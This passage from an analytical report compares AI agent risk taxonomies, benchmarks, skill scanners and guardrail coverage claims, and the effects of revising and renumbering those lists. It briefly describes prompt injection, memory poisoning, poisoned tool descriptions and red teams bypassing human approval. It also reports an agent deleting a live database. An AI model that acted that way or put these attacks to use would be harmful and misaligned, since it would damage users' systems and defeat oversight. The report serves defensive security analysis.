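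The same rule shaped one of the tests. To test the guardrail on other people's data, the team took cases from five public benchmarks, keeping only those that fitted its own taxonomy and whose danger was visible in a single message. It extracted the harmful text from longer attacks and discarded the rest. One benchmark contains 1,000 multi-turn records, of which 158 supplied a test case. The five benchmarks supplied 562 cases in total, which the team expanded to 3,435 by translating them. The largest model reached an F1 score of 91.29%, a measure that combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of attacks it caught. This is a good result for single messages, but it doesn't cover the attacks that the selection removed.

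Some entries counted as covered are only partly covered. *SingGuard-NSFA* counts ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) as covered but lists gradual goal hijacking over several turns among its limitations. Apparent coverage also depends heavily on the choice of list.

| Scheme | Items covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard's own taxonomy | 185 of 185 | 100% |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic Top 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
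| OWASP threat list, version 1.1 | 8 of 17 | 47% |

All four figures describe the same guardrail. The team published all of them, but an advertisement would probably use only one.

### What agent benchmarks leave out

Surveys of benchmarks find similar gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour by the risks they test. Nine deal mainly with groups of agents. None was designed mainly to test how errors cascade through a multi-step plan, whether agents act on their own hallucinations, or whether they behave the same way when a request is reworded. There are also no systematic tests of compaction, in which an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space and may lose an instruction.

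*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) compared ten benchmarks with eight measures that a company running an agent platform might want. Six of the eight had no coverage. For example, none of the benchmarks tests whether an agent must ask for permission again when its plan changes, how quickly an operator can withdraw a permission, or how long recovery takes after an attack. Three benchmarks do report whether agents can still complete ordinary tasks with defences switched on. The eight measures are the paper's own, so some of the gaps may only mean that other researchers had different aims. But the benchmarks cannot test one of the six, whether an agent uses tools beyond its declared scope, because none of them includes a declaration of what the agent may do.

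Developers' own tests have comparable gaps. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that agent projects may have ordinary software tests but lack adversarial tests for untrusted content, replays of multi-step behaviour, and security tests for powerful actions. AgentGPT, for example, inserts text from outside sources into prompts but has no matching adversarial test. The study recommends tests that fail when someone removes a safeguard, such as an approval step or a sandbox. Because such a test checks one defence, it remains useful even if OWASP later renames or divides the risk category.

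### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The lists themselves have also been measured for coverage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats and put OWASP's agent work first, with 65.3% coverage.

A generative AI model produced the threats, proposing about 1,700 candidates from an 86-chapter description of agent systems that included material on NVIDIA's own software. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, who checked whether the threats were plausible and specific to groups of agents. The study says that its threats need not correspond to real attacks or confirmed vulnerabilities. The 65.3% is therefore a share of potential threats that a model proposed and one reviewer checked.

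The scale runs from 1 to 3. A 3 means that a framework deals with the threat directly, and a 2 means that it gives moderate or indirect guidance. A 1 is defined as "minimal guidance", but the study also gives it to threats for which no framework offers even indirect help. A framework can therefore average 1 without offering any help. OWASP's average of 1.798 is about 60% of the maximum, but only about 40% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

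The 65.3% figure does not have this flaw because it includes only scores of 2 or 3, but it treats indirect and direct guidance as equal.

| OWASP's score | Threats | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, direct | 28 | 14.5% |
| 2, moderate or indirect | 98 | 50.8% |
| 1, minimal or none | 67 | 34.7% |

The study gives every threat the same weight, so the result also depends on how finely it divided each subject. Data leakage has 34 items and injection has seven, so a framework that ignored injection would lose less than four percentage points, although prompt injection is first on OWASP's LLM list. One of the five threats that no framework covers is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category that nobody could write specific advice for.

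The abstract also states that no framework covers the majority of any category, which contradicts the study's own figures. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, which requires at least 11 of them to score 2 or more. OWASP may well deserve first place, but the ranking is weak evidence of that because it depends so much on how the threats were generated and counted.

Chang and colleagues offer a simpler comparison of Cisco's framework with its rivals in a seven-row table. Only Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" in every row, which is unsurprising because the rows largely follow the principles Cisco used to design it.

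### Scanners for agent skills

Marketplaces for agent skills sometimes show reports from several security scanners side by side. Each scanner has its own risk categories, which makes it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same problem. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates the scanners' categories into a common set of mechanisms, such as code execution or dependency manipulation, and counts each combination of a skill and a mechanism once.

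| | Marketplace skills | Known malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Skills compared | 386 | 317 |
| Scanners | SkillSpector, Snyk, Socket, Agent Trust Hub | Cisco, SkillSpector, Caterpillar |
| Combinations reported | 773 | 828 |
| Reported by only one scanner | 618 (79.9%) | 682 (82.4%) |

Some of the disagreement between the scanners is about labels, so it does not show that each one misses four fifths of the dangers. In one malicious skill, Cisco and Caterpillar both flagged the same command, which downloads a program and runs it. Cisco classed it as a supply-chain attack. Caterpillar filed it under data exfiltration but described it as remote code execution. The common scheme counts these as two mechanisms, each reported by one scanner.

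Other disagreements are about whether there is a problem at all. One skill for voice messages includes an access token, which works like a password, in a command. Snyk rated this a severe risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector let it through with a medium-severity warning about something else, and Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed it without mentioning the token. The study does not measure how much of the 80% comes from labels and how much from detection. Some of the findings may be false alarms, since the marketplace skills are not known to be harmful.

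The same uncertainty affects the advice to combine scanners. Agent Trust Hub and SkillSpector together account for 91.5% of the combinations in the marketplace sample. But that is a percentage of everything the four scanners reported, so a scanner that raised many false alarms would look valuable, and a danger that all four missed would not count. Gao and colleagues warn that several scanners may agree a skill is low-risk because they all miss the same risks.

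They also found at least two mechanisms in 271 of the 317 malicious skills. A language model helped assign some of the labels behind this count, and people have not yet reviewed the labels it added. If the figure is roughly right, tests that examine one mechanism at a time do not cover the combinations found in most of these skills.

### How endpoint products used ATT&CK

Security companies advertised their coverage of attack catalogues long before there were lists of AI agent risks. Endpoint detection products watch computers for signs of an intrusion, and their makers label detection rules with techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (USENIX Security 2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the rules of three products with the 191 techniques then in the catalogue.

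| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Techniques with at least one high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

Coverage by Splunk and Elastic fell by about half when the researchers ignored rules that the vendors had given low or medium risk scores. Analysts are less likely to act on alerts from those rules, but one such rule is enough for a technique to count as covered. About a tenth of all techniques had only one rule in each product, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique.

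Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. When the researchers read MITRE's descriptions, they found good reasons for most of the gaps. For 21 techniques, the known detection methods work poorly, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers these products watch. A vendor that aimed for 100% coverage would have to add bad rules, so higher coverage could make a product worse.

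Two products could also cover the same technique without detecting the same attacks. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products mentioned in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products had any technique label in common. This was partly because the rules detected different behaviour. But in one case the same command would have triggered rules in all three products, and Splunk labelled it differently from the other two.

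Many customers did not know about these problems. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its clients took 90% coverage to mean they were 90% secure. MITRE's own guidelines advise against using ATT&CK as a checklist, but at least 19 vendors had used it in their marketing.

### Do lists decide what people test?

Critics of early codification fear that testers will check what is on a list and neglect everything else. The closest evidence is the endpoint study, which suggests that listing a technique is often not enough to get it covered. All three vendors knew the catalogue and had a commercial reason to cover more of it, yet they left much of it uncovered. They also favoured similar techniques, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. Most of the techniques that all three left out were hard to detect or outside the products' reach, so ease of detection probably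 affected coverage more than the list did.

The study cannot settle the question because it had no comparison group of vendors who did not use ATT&CK, whose rules might have been much narrower or about the same. The agent studies also don't separate the influence of a list from that of convenience. Failures in groups of agents appear in both OWASP lists but receive few tests, as one would expect if convenience matters more. Testing for them requires several working agents and a way to trace errors between them, while a prompt injection test may need only a line of text.

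Comparing risks just above and below the cut-off of a top-ten list would help show whether listing a risk leads to more tests for it. Suppose OWASP published the scores of the candidates that narrowly missed its list. If the tenth and eleventh risks had almost the same score, but the tenth gained many more tests over the following year, the list would be the most likely reason. Counting tests before and after publication would be easier but less convincing, because the incidents that put a risk on the list could also have prompted people to test for it.

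Lists arguably get risks tested that would otherwise be neglected. Without them, many developers would test only for prompt injection, the best-known attack. With Promptfoo's preset, a developer who has never heard of memory poisoning can test for it by adding one line to a file. The test may be crude, but other people can improve it. A shared list also makes omissions visible. Readers can see that SingGuard leaves out four of OWASP's ten entries. If a guardrail were compared only with its own taxonomy, its developers could claim that it covered everything.

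This benefit depends on how people report the results. People are likely to notice an empty row in a table and fill it, but a detector that passes without any data, or a claim of ten out of ten based on two tests per category, hides the same gap. Vendors could avoid this by publishing the number of tests and failures for each category and the sequences of categories they tested.

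## What the first revisions kept, added and broke

Test results can show that a risk category is wrong or missing, and editors can then change the list. Microsoft, OWASP and MITRE have revised their agent categories since early 2025, so readers can now compare some early guesses with later findings. Revision also causes problems for everyone who still cites the old version.

### Microsoft's taxonomy after a year of attacks

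Microsoft published the first version of its taxonomy in April 2025 as *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). It lists 27 failure modes, 16 in security and 11 in safety. The team interviewed outside developers, worked through possible failures with colleagues across Microsoft, and drew on some early red teaming. The team also considered agents that developers had only planned, so parts of the taxonomy were predictions.

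Microsoft released version 2.0 in June 2026, after its red team had spent 12 months attacking deployed agents. Microsoft writes that the results confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but it names none of the falsified ones in its announcement. A May 2025 interview with Pete Bryan, who led the work on the first version, allows a partial check. According to *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), he named agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, the bypassing of human approval, and memory poisoning as the more immediate challenges.

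Three of the four predictions held up well. The red team often got past human approval. Its most reliable way into a system was indirect prompt injection, in which planted text arrives through an outside source such as an email or document. Memory poisoning was also frequent. Microsoft gives no frequency for agent compromise. The same team made the predictions and ran the tests, so it may have found these failures partly because it was looking for them. Still, the attacks worked on deployed systems, which is better evidence than an interview.

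The categories Microsoft had called novel have less support so far. Six of them are security failures, such as adding a malicious agent to a group or impersonating an existing member, and none of the six appears among the findings Microsoft announced. Bryan and colleagues expected all six mainly in multi-agent systems, which may have been rare among the products the red team attacked. If so, we can't tell from a year of testing whether a category is wrong or was introduced too early.

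Red teaming provides even less evidence about the 11 safety failures. They include the gradual loss of knowledge in a company that leaves its bookkeeping to an agent, and a user's emotional attachment to an agent. No attacker could demonstrate either in a short engagement. One safety prediction came close to a real event. The 2025 paper describes an agent that is running out of database space and deletes records to make room for new ones. Three months later, Replit's agent deleted a live database, though not to save space.

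Version 2.0 adds seven categories, all about attacks. The table sorts them by the most likely reason they were not in version 1.0.

| Added category | What it covers | Closest category in version 1.0 | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Instructions hidden in what the agent sees on a screen | Indirect prompt injection | New technology |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Poisoned tool descriptions, or one server overriding another | Function compromise | New technology |
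| Agentic supply chain compromise | Third-party components that carry hostile instructions in plain language | Function compromise | New technology |
| Goal hijacking | Redirecting an agent's goal without taking over the agent | Agent compromise | Finer division |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent that lies about its identity or permissions to the agent in charge | Agent impersonation | Finer division |
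| Session context contamination | Early input that biases later steps of a long session | Memory poisoning | Omission |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | An agent that reveals its tools, prompts or approval rules | None | Omission |

"New technology" here means technology that few people were using yet. When version 1.0 appeared, MCP was five months old and Anthropic's computer use was six. The first paper recommends limiting which parts of a screen an agent can use, but it has no category for attacks that reach the agent through the screen. Use then grew quickly. Microsoft counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software for 2025 and 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace. If Microsoft had waited a year to publish, it would probably have included all three categories from the start.

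Waiting alone might not have prevented the two omissions. OWASP had listed system prompt leaks as a risk in November 2024. Bryan and colleagues included known weaknesses of language models only if agents added something new to them, and they may have thought agents added nothing to this one. Microsoft now writes that a leak from a chatbot is mostly embarrassing, whereas an agent that reveals its tools and approval rules shows an attacker what to target. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks began with such a leak, which the testers often got just by asking. Session contamination was also foreseeable. The first paper mentions Crescendo, a known method of manipulating a model through a series of harmless-looking messages, but only as something that might happen between agents.

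The revision closed these gaps but created new overlaps. For example, a third-party MCP server with a poisoned tool description fits both MCP abuse and supply chain compromise. Microsoft also mentions no removed or merged categories in its announcement, even though some predictions had failed. If all 27 remain, the taxonomy now has 34 categories, about a quarter more. Anyone planning tests would benefit from knowing which categories had no support from a year of attacks.

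### Fifteen threats, seventeen threats and ten entries

OWASP had less new evidence when it revised its threat list in December 2025, ten months after the first version. Because the list is unranked, OWASP could add the two new threats, protocol flaws (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17), at the end. Old references therefore still point to the right item.

But a category can keep its number while its content changes. OWASP extended T9, on false identities, to cover the theft of an agent's permanent account. Its example is Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft announced three months after the first version of the list. A company that counted T9 incidents throughout 2025 would therefore have been using a broader definition by the end of the year. The title of T16, "Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse", fits only part of its content, because T16 also covers MCP, which connects agents to tools and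 not to one another.

The list still includes some weak evidence. Version 1.1 illustrates misaligned behaviour (T7) with a military simulation in which a drone reportedly treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, with lethal results. The US Air Force colonel who told this story in 2023 said soon afterwards that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation.

OWASP published the Agentic Top 10 in the same month as version 1.1. The table matches the two lists by title and description, though some threats could reasonably fit under other entries.

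| Agentic Top 10 | Closest threats in version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | T2 tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | T3 privilege compromise; T9 identity spoofing |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T17 supply chain compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | T11 unexpected remote code execution |
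| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | T1 memory poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | T12 communication poisoning; T16 protocol abuse |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | T5 cascading hallucinations |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T13 rogue agents |
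| No entry of their own | T4 resource overload; T8 untraceability; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

Most of the early threats remained in the December list of ten, often merged with a related threat. Supply chain compromise rose the most, from having no threat number in February to fourth place in December.

Of the three threats without an entry, two seem to have been harmful to leave out. Just eight months later, OWASP moved the LLM Top 10 entry that corresponds to resource overload from tenth to sixth. Untraceability harms nobody directly, which may be why it has no entry, but without good logs a company cannot tell which of the other failures it has suffered. A team working from the ten entries will have to look for advice on logging within them or in another document.

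OWASP's December 2025 documents already had counterparts for five of the seven categories that Microsoft added in June 2026. The other two were capability disclosure and visual attacks on computer-use agents. The overlap is only weak confirmation of the five shared categories, because Bryan's red team helped shape OWASP's list, as he writes in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The two without counterparts are more informative, because they suggest what a year of attacks added to what the experts already agreed on.

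### Small releases and evidence labels in ATLAS

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. A project that began in 2024 and finished its latest phase in April 2026 contributed more than 45 techniques and subtechniques, over 20 case studies and at least ten mitigations. The sixteen participating organisations include security vendors, as well as five banks and a hospital operator that mainly want to protect their own systems.

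ATLAS also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence behind it, and its website can filter techniques by label. A technique is "feasible" if research has shown it can work, "demonstrated" if someone has used it successfully against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE can therefore publish a speculative technique early without presenting it as an established threat, and upgrade the label when an incident occurs. One incident is enough for a technique to be labeled "realized", so the labels do not measure how often a technique is used.

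Cunningham and Dotter present the monthly schedule as a way to get updates out faster and do not discuss its drawbacks for users. The most obvious drawback is that coverage figures go out of date. Suppose a product detects 42 of 84 techniques, or 50%. Over the next year, MITRE adds 12 techniques and the vendor writes rules for three of them. The product now detects 45 of 96, so its coverage has fallen to 47% even though it has improved. Two vendors who quote coverage from different months may also be using different totals.

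The labels can also change a company's obligations. A bank might require its suppliers to test against every "realized" technique. Each time MITRE upgrades a technique to "realized", the suppliers have to write another test, even though nobody at the bank decided to add one. The bank may want this, since the new duty follows a real attack, but the suppliers need to know which release applies and how long they have to comply.

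These drawbacks are modest because ATLAS does not number techniques by rank. A new technique gets a new number, and an old test still refers to the technique it was written for.

### Three meanings of LLM06

The LLM Top 10 numbers its entries by rank, so a change in the ranking changes the codes. LLM06 has had three meanings in three years. Akinciborg's *Why the 2025 Update Matters* lists Sensitive Information Disclosure as number six before the 2025 edition. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 meant Excessive Agency. In the 2026 edition, it means Unbounded Consumption, which covers attacks that exhaust a system or run up its bills, and Excessive Agency is LLM03.

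The table follows the ten current subjects through the three editions. The 2026 order comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Subject in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 |
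| Data and model poisoning | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM04, as denial of service | LLM10 | LLM06 |
| Misinformation | LLM09, as overreliance | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Hidden context exposure | None | LLM07, as system prompt leakage | LLM08 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | LLM08 | LLM09 |
| Improper output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |

Only prompt injection has kept its code throughout. Eight of the ten codes changed meaning in August 2026.

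Suppose a company wrote 40 tests for LLM06 in 2025, each of which tempts an agent into an action beyond its task. In September 2026, the company's report still says that the agent passed all 40 tests for LLM06. A customer who looks up LLM06 in the new edition will conclude that the agent can withstand attempts to run up its bills, though nobody has tested that. The customer may also take the report's LLM03 results, which come from supply-chain checks, as proof that the agent's permissions are under control.

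A contract can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a supplier agreed in March 2026 to protect its product against LLM06, and in October its agent deletes the customer's files. The customer argues that the supplier promised to limit what the agent could do. The supplier replies that LLM06 is about runaway costs. A court would probably ask what the two parties meant in March and side with the customer, but they would have paid lawyers to settle a dispute they could have avoided by putting the edition's year in the contract. If the contract instead required the current edition, as the payment card standard once did with the Web Top 10, the supplier's duty would have changed when the list did in August.

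Trend lines can be misleading even when no dispute exposes the error. Suppose a security team files its incidents by code and switches to the new edition in August. Every month it records 20 incidents of excessive agency, ten of improper output handling, eight in the supply chain and five of unbounded consumption.

| Code | July 2026 | September 2026 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | 8 (supply chain) | 20 (excessive agency) | Up 150% |
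| LLM06 | 20 (excessive agency) | 5 (unbounded consumption) | Down 75% |
| LLM10 | 5 (unbounded consumption) | 10 (improper output handling) | Up 100% |

A manager who looks at the line for LLM06 will think a serious problem has nearly gone away, when only the numbering has changed.

Converting old records is easy in principle, because each 2025 subject has exactly one 2026 code. The codes move in two loops:

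3 → 4 → 5 → 10 → 6 → 3 and 7 → 8 → 9 → 7.

All the changes have to happen at once, however. An engineer who replaces LLM03 with LLM04 in a file, then LLM04 with LLM05, and so on in numerical order, will end up with four different subjects under LLM06 and three under LLM07. The original codes are then impossible to recover from the file. Conversion also requires knowing which edition each record used, which records without a year do not show.

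Crosswalks also need updating. OWASP mapped the 2026 entries to nine outside frameworks, according to SC Media. A table with a row for each entry and a column for each framework has 90 cells, and the new numbering affects 72 of them even if every match is still correct. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes a larger crosswalk that covers 51 vulnerabilities from four lists, so a new edition of any of the four can make part of it outdated.

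### Confusion after August 2026

Mistakes appeared soon after the new edition. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* swaps two subjects, listing Insecure Output Handling as LLM06 and Unbounded Consumption as LLM10. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, makes the same error in a table of all ten entries, where only the first three codes are right. Two months later, the summary of Simpson's *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) still mentioned model theft, which has had no entry of its own since the 2023 list.

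OWASP's website added to the confusion. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that on 5 August the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest and said that no newer one existed, although a separate resource page already offered the 2026 edition. The main page had not changed a week later. OWASP counts more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours, so for a while many people were using it while the main page still presented the 2025 edition as current.

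Some citations already left out the year before the renumbering. In April 2026 someone added *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* (Wilson, 2025) to a public bibliography with the tags LLM01 to LLM10 but no edition. Microsoft's first agent taxonomy cites "LLM09: Overreliance" when discussing the effects of relying too much on agents. OWASP had replaced that entry with Misinformation five months earlier, and LLM09 now refers to weaknesses in the databases that models retrieve text from. Microsoft's link includes the edition's year, so a careful reader can still find the right page.

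OWASP prints the year after each code, as in "LLM06:2025", and its own threat list follows this practice. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from users who leave the year out, but people predictably shorten long codes. OWASP could remove the problem by giving each subject a permanent identifier and printing the rank beside it, so that readers with little time would still see what to address first. The Agentic Top 10 also uses ranked codes, and its first revision may cause the same trouble unless OWASP separates the identifier from the rank.

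Using names instead of codes solves only part of the problem. Invicti reports that Prompt Injection now includes attacks that combine text with images or other media, and attacks that persist in memory. Data and Model Poisoning now includes the misuse of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A rise in either category after August 2026 could come from the broader definition. The previous edition had similarly broadened the entry on denial of service, renaming it Unbounded Consumption and adding what Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls "Denial of Wallet".

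Some of these changes were worth the disruption. OWASP renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened it to include tool descriptions and policy information as well as the developer's instructions. Microsoft had added a similar category two months earlier because its red team kept exploiting such leaks. The change made old and new counts less comparable, but the original entry left out part of what attackers look for in an agent.

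### Eight editions of the Web Top 10

The Web Top 10 has used ranked codes since 2003, and web security practitioners have coped with the changes in what the codes mean. A7 has stood for error handling, authentication, cryptographic storage, access control, cross-site scripting and, since 2021, authentication again. Experienced users learned to cite the year with the code. They also had longer to adjust, because the eight editions from 2003 to 2025 were about three years apart on average, while the three editions of the LLM Top 10 were 18 months apart.

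The long record also shows which kinds of category last.

| Subject | Editions with an entry | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | All eight | Absorbed cross-site scripting in 2021 |
| Access control | All eight | Two entries from 2007 to 2013, one again from 2017 |
| Authentication | All eight | Several changes of name |
| Cryptography | All eight | Two entries in 2007 and 2010; "Sensitive Data Exposure" in 2013 and 2017 |
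| Misconfiguration | All but 2007 | Second place in 2025 |
| Cross-site scripting | 2003 to 2017 | Merged into injection |
| Error handling | 2003, 2004, 2007, 2025 | Returned as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" |
| Outdated components | 2013 to 2025 | Widened to the whole software supply chain in 2025 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 2007, 2010, 2013 | Later counted under access control |
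| Buffer overflows | 2003, 2004 | Dropped |
| Unvalidated redirects | 2010, 2013 | Later counted under access control |
| Malicious file execution | 2007 | Dropped |
| XML external entities | 2017 | Merged into misconfiguration |
| Insecure deserialization | 2017 | Merged into software and data integrity failures |
| Server-side request forgery | 2021 | Merged into access control in 2025 |

Entries named after a particular flaw or technique rarely lasted. Cross-site scripting had its own entry in six editions, but the other seven narrow entries in the table averaged fewer than two. Most of them ended up inside a broader category. Malicious file execution was a real danger, but mainly to programs written in the language PHP, and OWASP removed it in 2010 after safer default settings in PHP had made the attack less common.

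Broad categories generally lasted longer, since almost any new flaw can count as a failure of access control. An exception was "Unvalidated Input", which came first in 2004 and was gone by 2007, probably because it was a cause of several other entries. Broad categories can also group flaws that need different fixes. SQL injection and cross-site scripting have shared an entry since 2021, but developers prevent them in different parts of a program. Developers could learn exactly what to add to each form from a narrow entry on request forgery, and its removal once frameworks did this automatically was arguably a success.

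The categories that OWASP dropped and later restored show the risk of cutting too early. OWASP dropped misconfiguration in 2007 because the editors did not consider it a software problem, and restored it in 2010 because it was common and harmful regardless. Error handling was missing from the list for 15 years. Both were in the first edition, which its founder described as anecdotal, so some early guesses were better than the later decisions to remove them.

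One entry in the LLM Top 10 has already become dated, as malicious file execution did. The 2023 edition listed "Insecure Plugin Design" when plugins were the main way to connect ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI retired its plugins in April 2024, and OWASP dropped the entry from its next edition that November, although models still used tools and attackers still abused them. Microsoft's new category for MCP and plugins could become dated too if another protocol replaces MCP. OWASP's T16 covers many of the same attacks but names MCP only in its description, which the editors can update without changing the title.

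## When it pays to codify early

If OWASP had waited another year before listing the risks of language models, it might never have published the plugin entry that soon became dated. But developers connecting plugins in 2023 would have had no entry to consult. Writers on technology, economics and law have debated this trade-off since at least 1980. They wrote mostly about machines, network protocols and statutes, which are harder to replace than a list of names, so their conclusions need some adjustment for risk categories.

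### Theories of timing

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, explains it as an early knowledge problem followed by a late power problem. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

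The dilemma applies to the lists as well as to agents. Engineers can still change the protocols between agents, and editors can change a list most easily while few contracts and tests cite it. Collingridge and others recommended keeping technology flexible enough to correct. De Jong doubts that this is enough, because designers must foresee which parts will need to change, and because flexibility often amounts to a periodic review that changes little. OWASP had the first problem with the ranked codes in its LLM Top 10.

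Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that an industry can stay with an inferior standard even when every company in it would prefer a better one, a problem they called excess inertia. It can happen when companies are unsure what the others want, because each may wait for another to move first. It cannot happen if the companies have identical preferences and complete information, because whoever moves first can count on the rest to follow.

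A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both moved to a better risk list, but a company that moved alone would lose 2 because its reports would no longer match the other's. If *x* is the chance that the other company also moves, moving is worth

3*x* − 2(1 − *x*),

which is positive only when *x* is above 40%. Two companies that each put the chance at 30% will both keep the worse list.

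Risk categories are less prone to this than hardware interfaces. A plug fits only one kind of socket, but a company can file an incident under both an old code and a new one, or use a crosswalk between them. If this reduces the loss from moving alone to 0.5, a company should move if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that the other company will too. This advantage disappears when a contract or audit form accepts only one scheme.

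David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, had a theory that a committee should write a standard in the quiet period between the burst of research on a new subject and the later wave of corporate investment. *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014), a passage reposted from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*, calls this the "apocalypse of the two elephants", where the elephants are the research and the investment. A committee that starts too early does not yet understand the subject. If it starts too late, companies have already invested in their own methods and ignore the standard.

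Tanenbaum's example is OSI, a family of network protocols that many experts in 1989 expected to replace all others. By the time OSI appeared, universities were already using the rival TCP/IP protocols, and vendors did not want to support a second set until they had to. Every company waited for the others to go first, much as in Farrell and Saloner's model, and OSI never took hold.

AI agents have had no such quiet period. OWASP released its first threat list three months after Anthropic published MCP, when companies were already building products. In Clark's theory, people who write standards in these conditions may get crushed between the elephants. This could happen to a protocol for agent identity, because companies would have to build it into their products. Companies don't need to build a second product to use a list of risks, so they have less reason to ignore one that arrives late.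 OSI is also only one case, and Meek (1996), in *Too Soon, Too Late, Too Narrow, Too Wide, Too Shallow, Too Deep*, writes that there are plenty of anecdotes about why standards succeed or fail but few general principles to draw from them.

Clark did not think waiting was always safe. In *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), a talk to the engineers who write the Internet's standards, he compared large problems that still seem distant to elephants. He advised his audience always to ask what would happen if they did nothing. His summary of the security plan at the time was to leave it to the computers at the ends of the network and "Pray." Bradner reports in *Internet architecture* (2006) that Clark gave the talk to the same organisation again more than ten years later.

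In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, with standards, whose content courts set afterwards when they apply them to what someone did. A duty to take reasonable care is a standard. A rule costs more to write but less to apply, so it makes most sense when the same situation arises often.

Suppose a detailed rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a general duty costs 10 to write and 4 each time. The rule becomes cheaper after 30 cases. If agents change so quickly that the rule needs rewriting every year, the rule is cheaper only if there are more than 30 cases a year.

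Kaplow's reasoning suggests that the right time to codify differs by category. Prompt injection attempts are common and often similar, so detailed tests for them should soon save more work than they take to write. Cases of rogue agents are rarer and vary more, so a general duty to keep an agent within its task may work better until more cases accumulate. OWASP nevertheless published its Rogue Agents entry on the same day and in the same format as Agent Goal Hijack, its entry for prompt injection against agents.

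Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that most decisions should wait. He writes that regulators of new technology end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Cumbersome procedures then make the rules slow to correct, and established companies benefit because they helped write them. He would rather courts apply the general law on negligence, contract and fraud case by case.

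Dickinson's argument is weaker against voluntary lists, because he is criticising statutes and regulations, and OWASP can revise a list without legislation or rulemaking. Relying on courts would not necessarily keep the lists out of the law. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs some measure of what careful companies do, and the Technology Policy Institute expects published frameworks to provide it. Courts also learn only from the cases that reach them, and a case requires a victim who knows that an agent caused the harm and can afford to sue.

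### A model of the choice

A small model helps show which of these considerations matter most. An organisation can publish its categories now or wait one period. Publishing now yields a benefit *b* during that period, because people share a vocabulary and start testing sooner. The categories turn out to be wrong with probability *p*. In that case, the organisation and its users must spend *s* revising the list and everything that cites it, in addition to the *m* they have already lost on misdirected testing.

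Assume for now that waiting reveals the right categories. Both choices then lead to the same list in the second period, so they differ only in the early benefit and the cost of early mistakes. Publishing now is better when

*b* > *p*(*s* + *m*).

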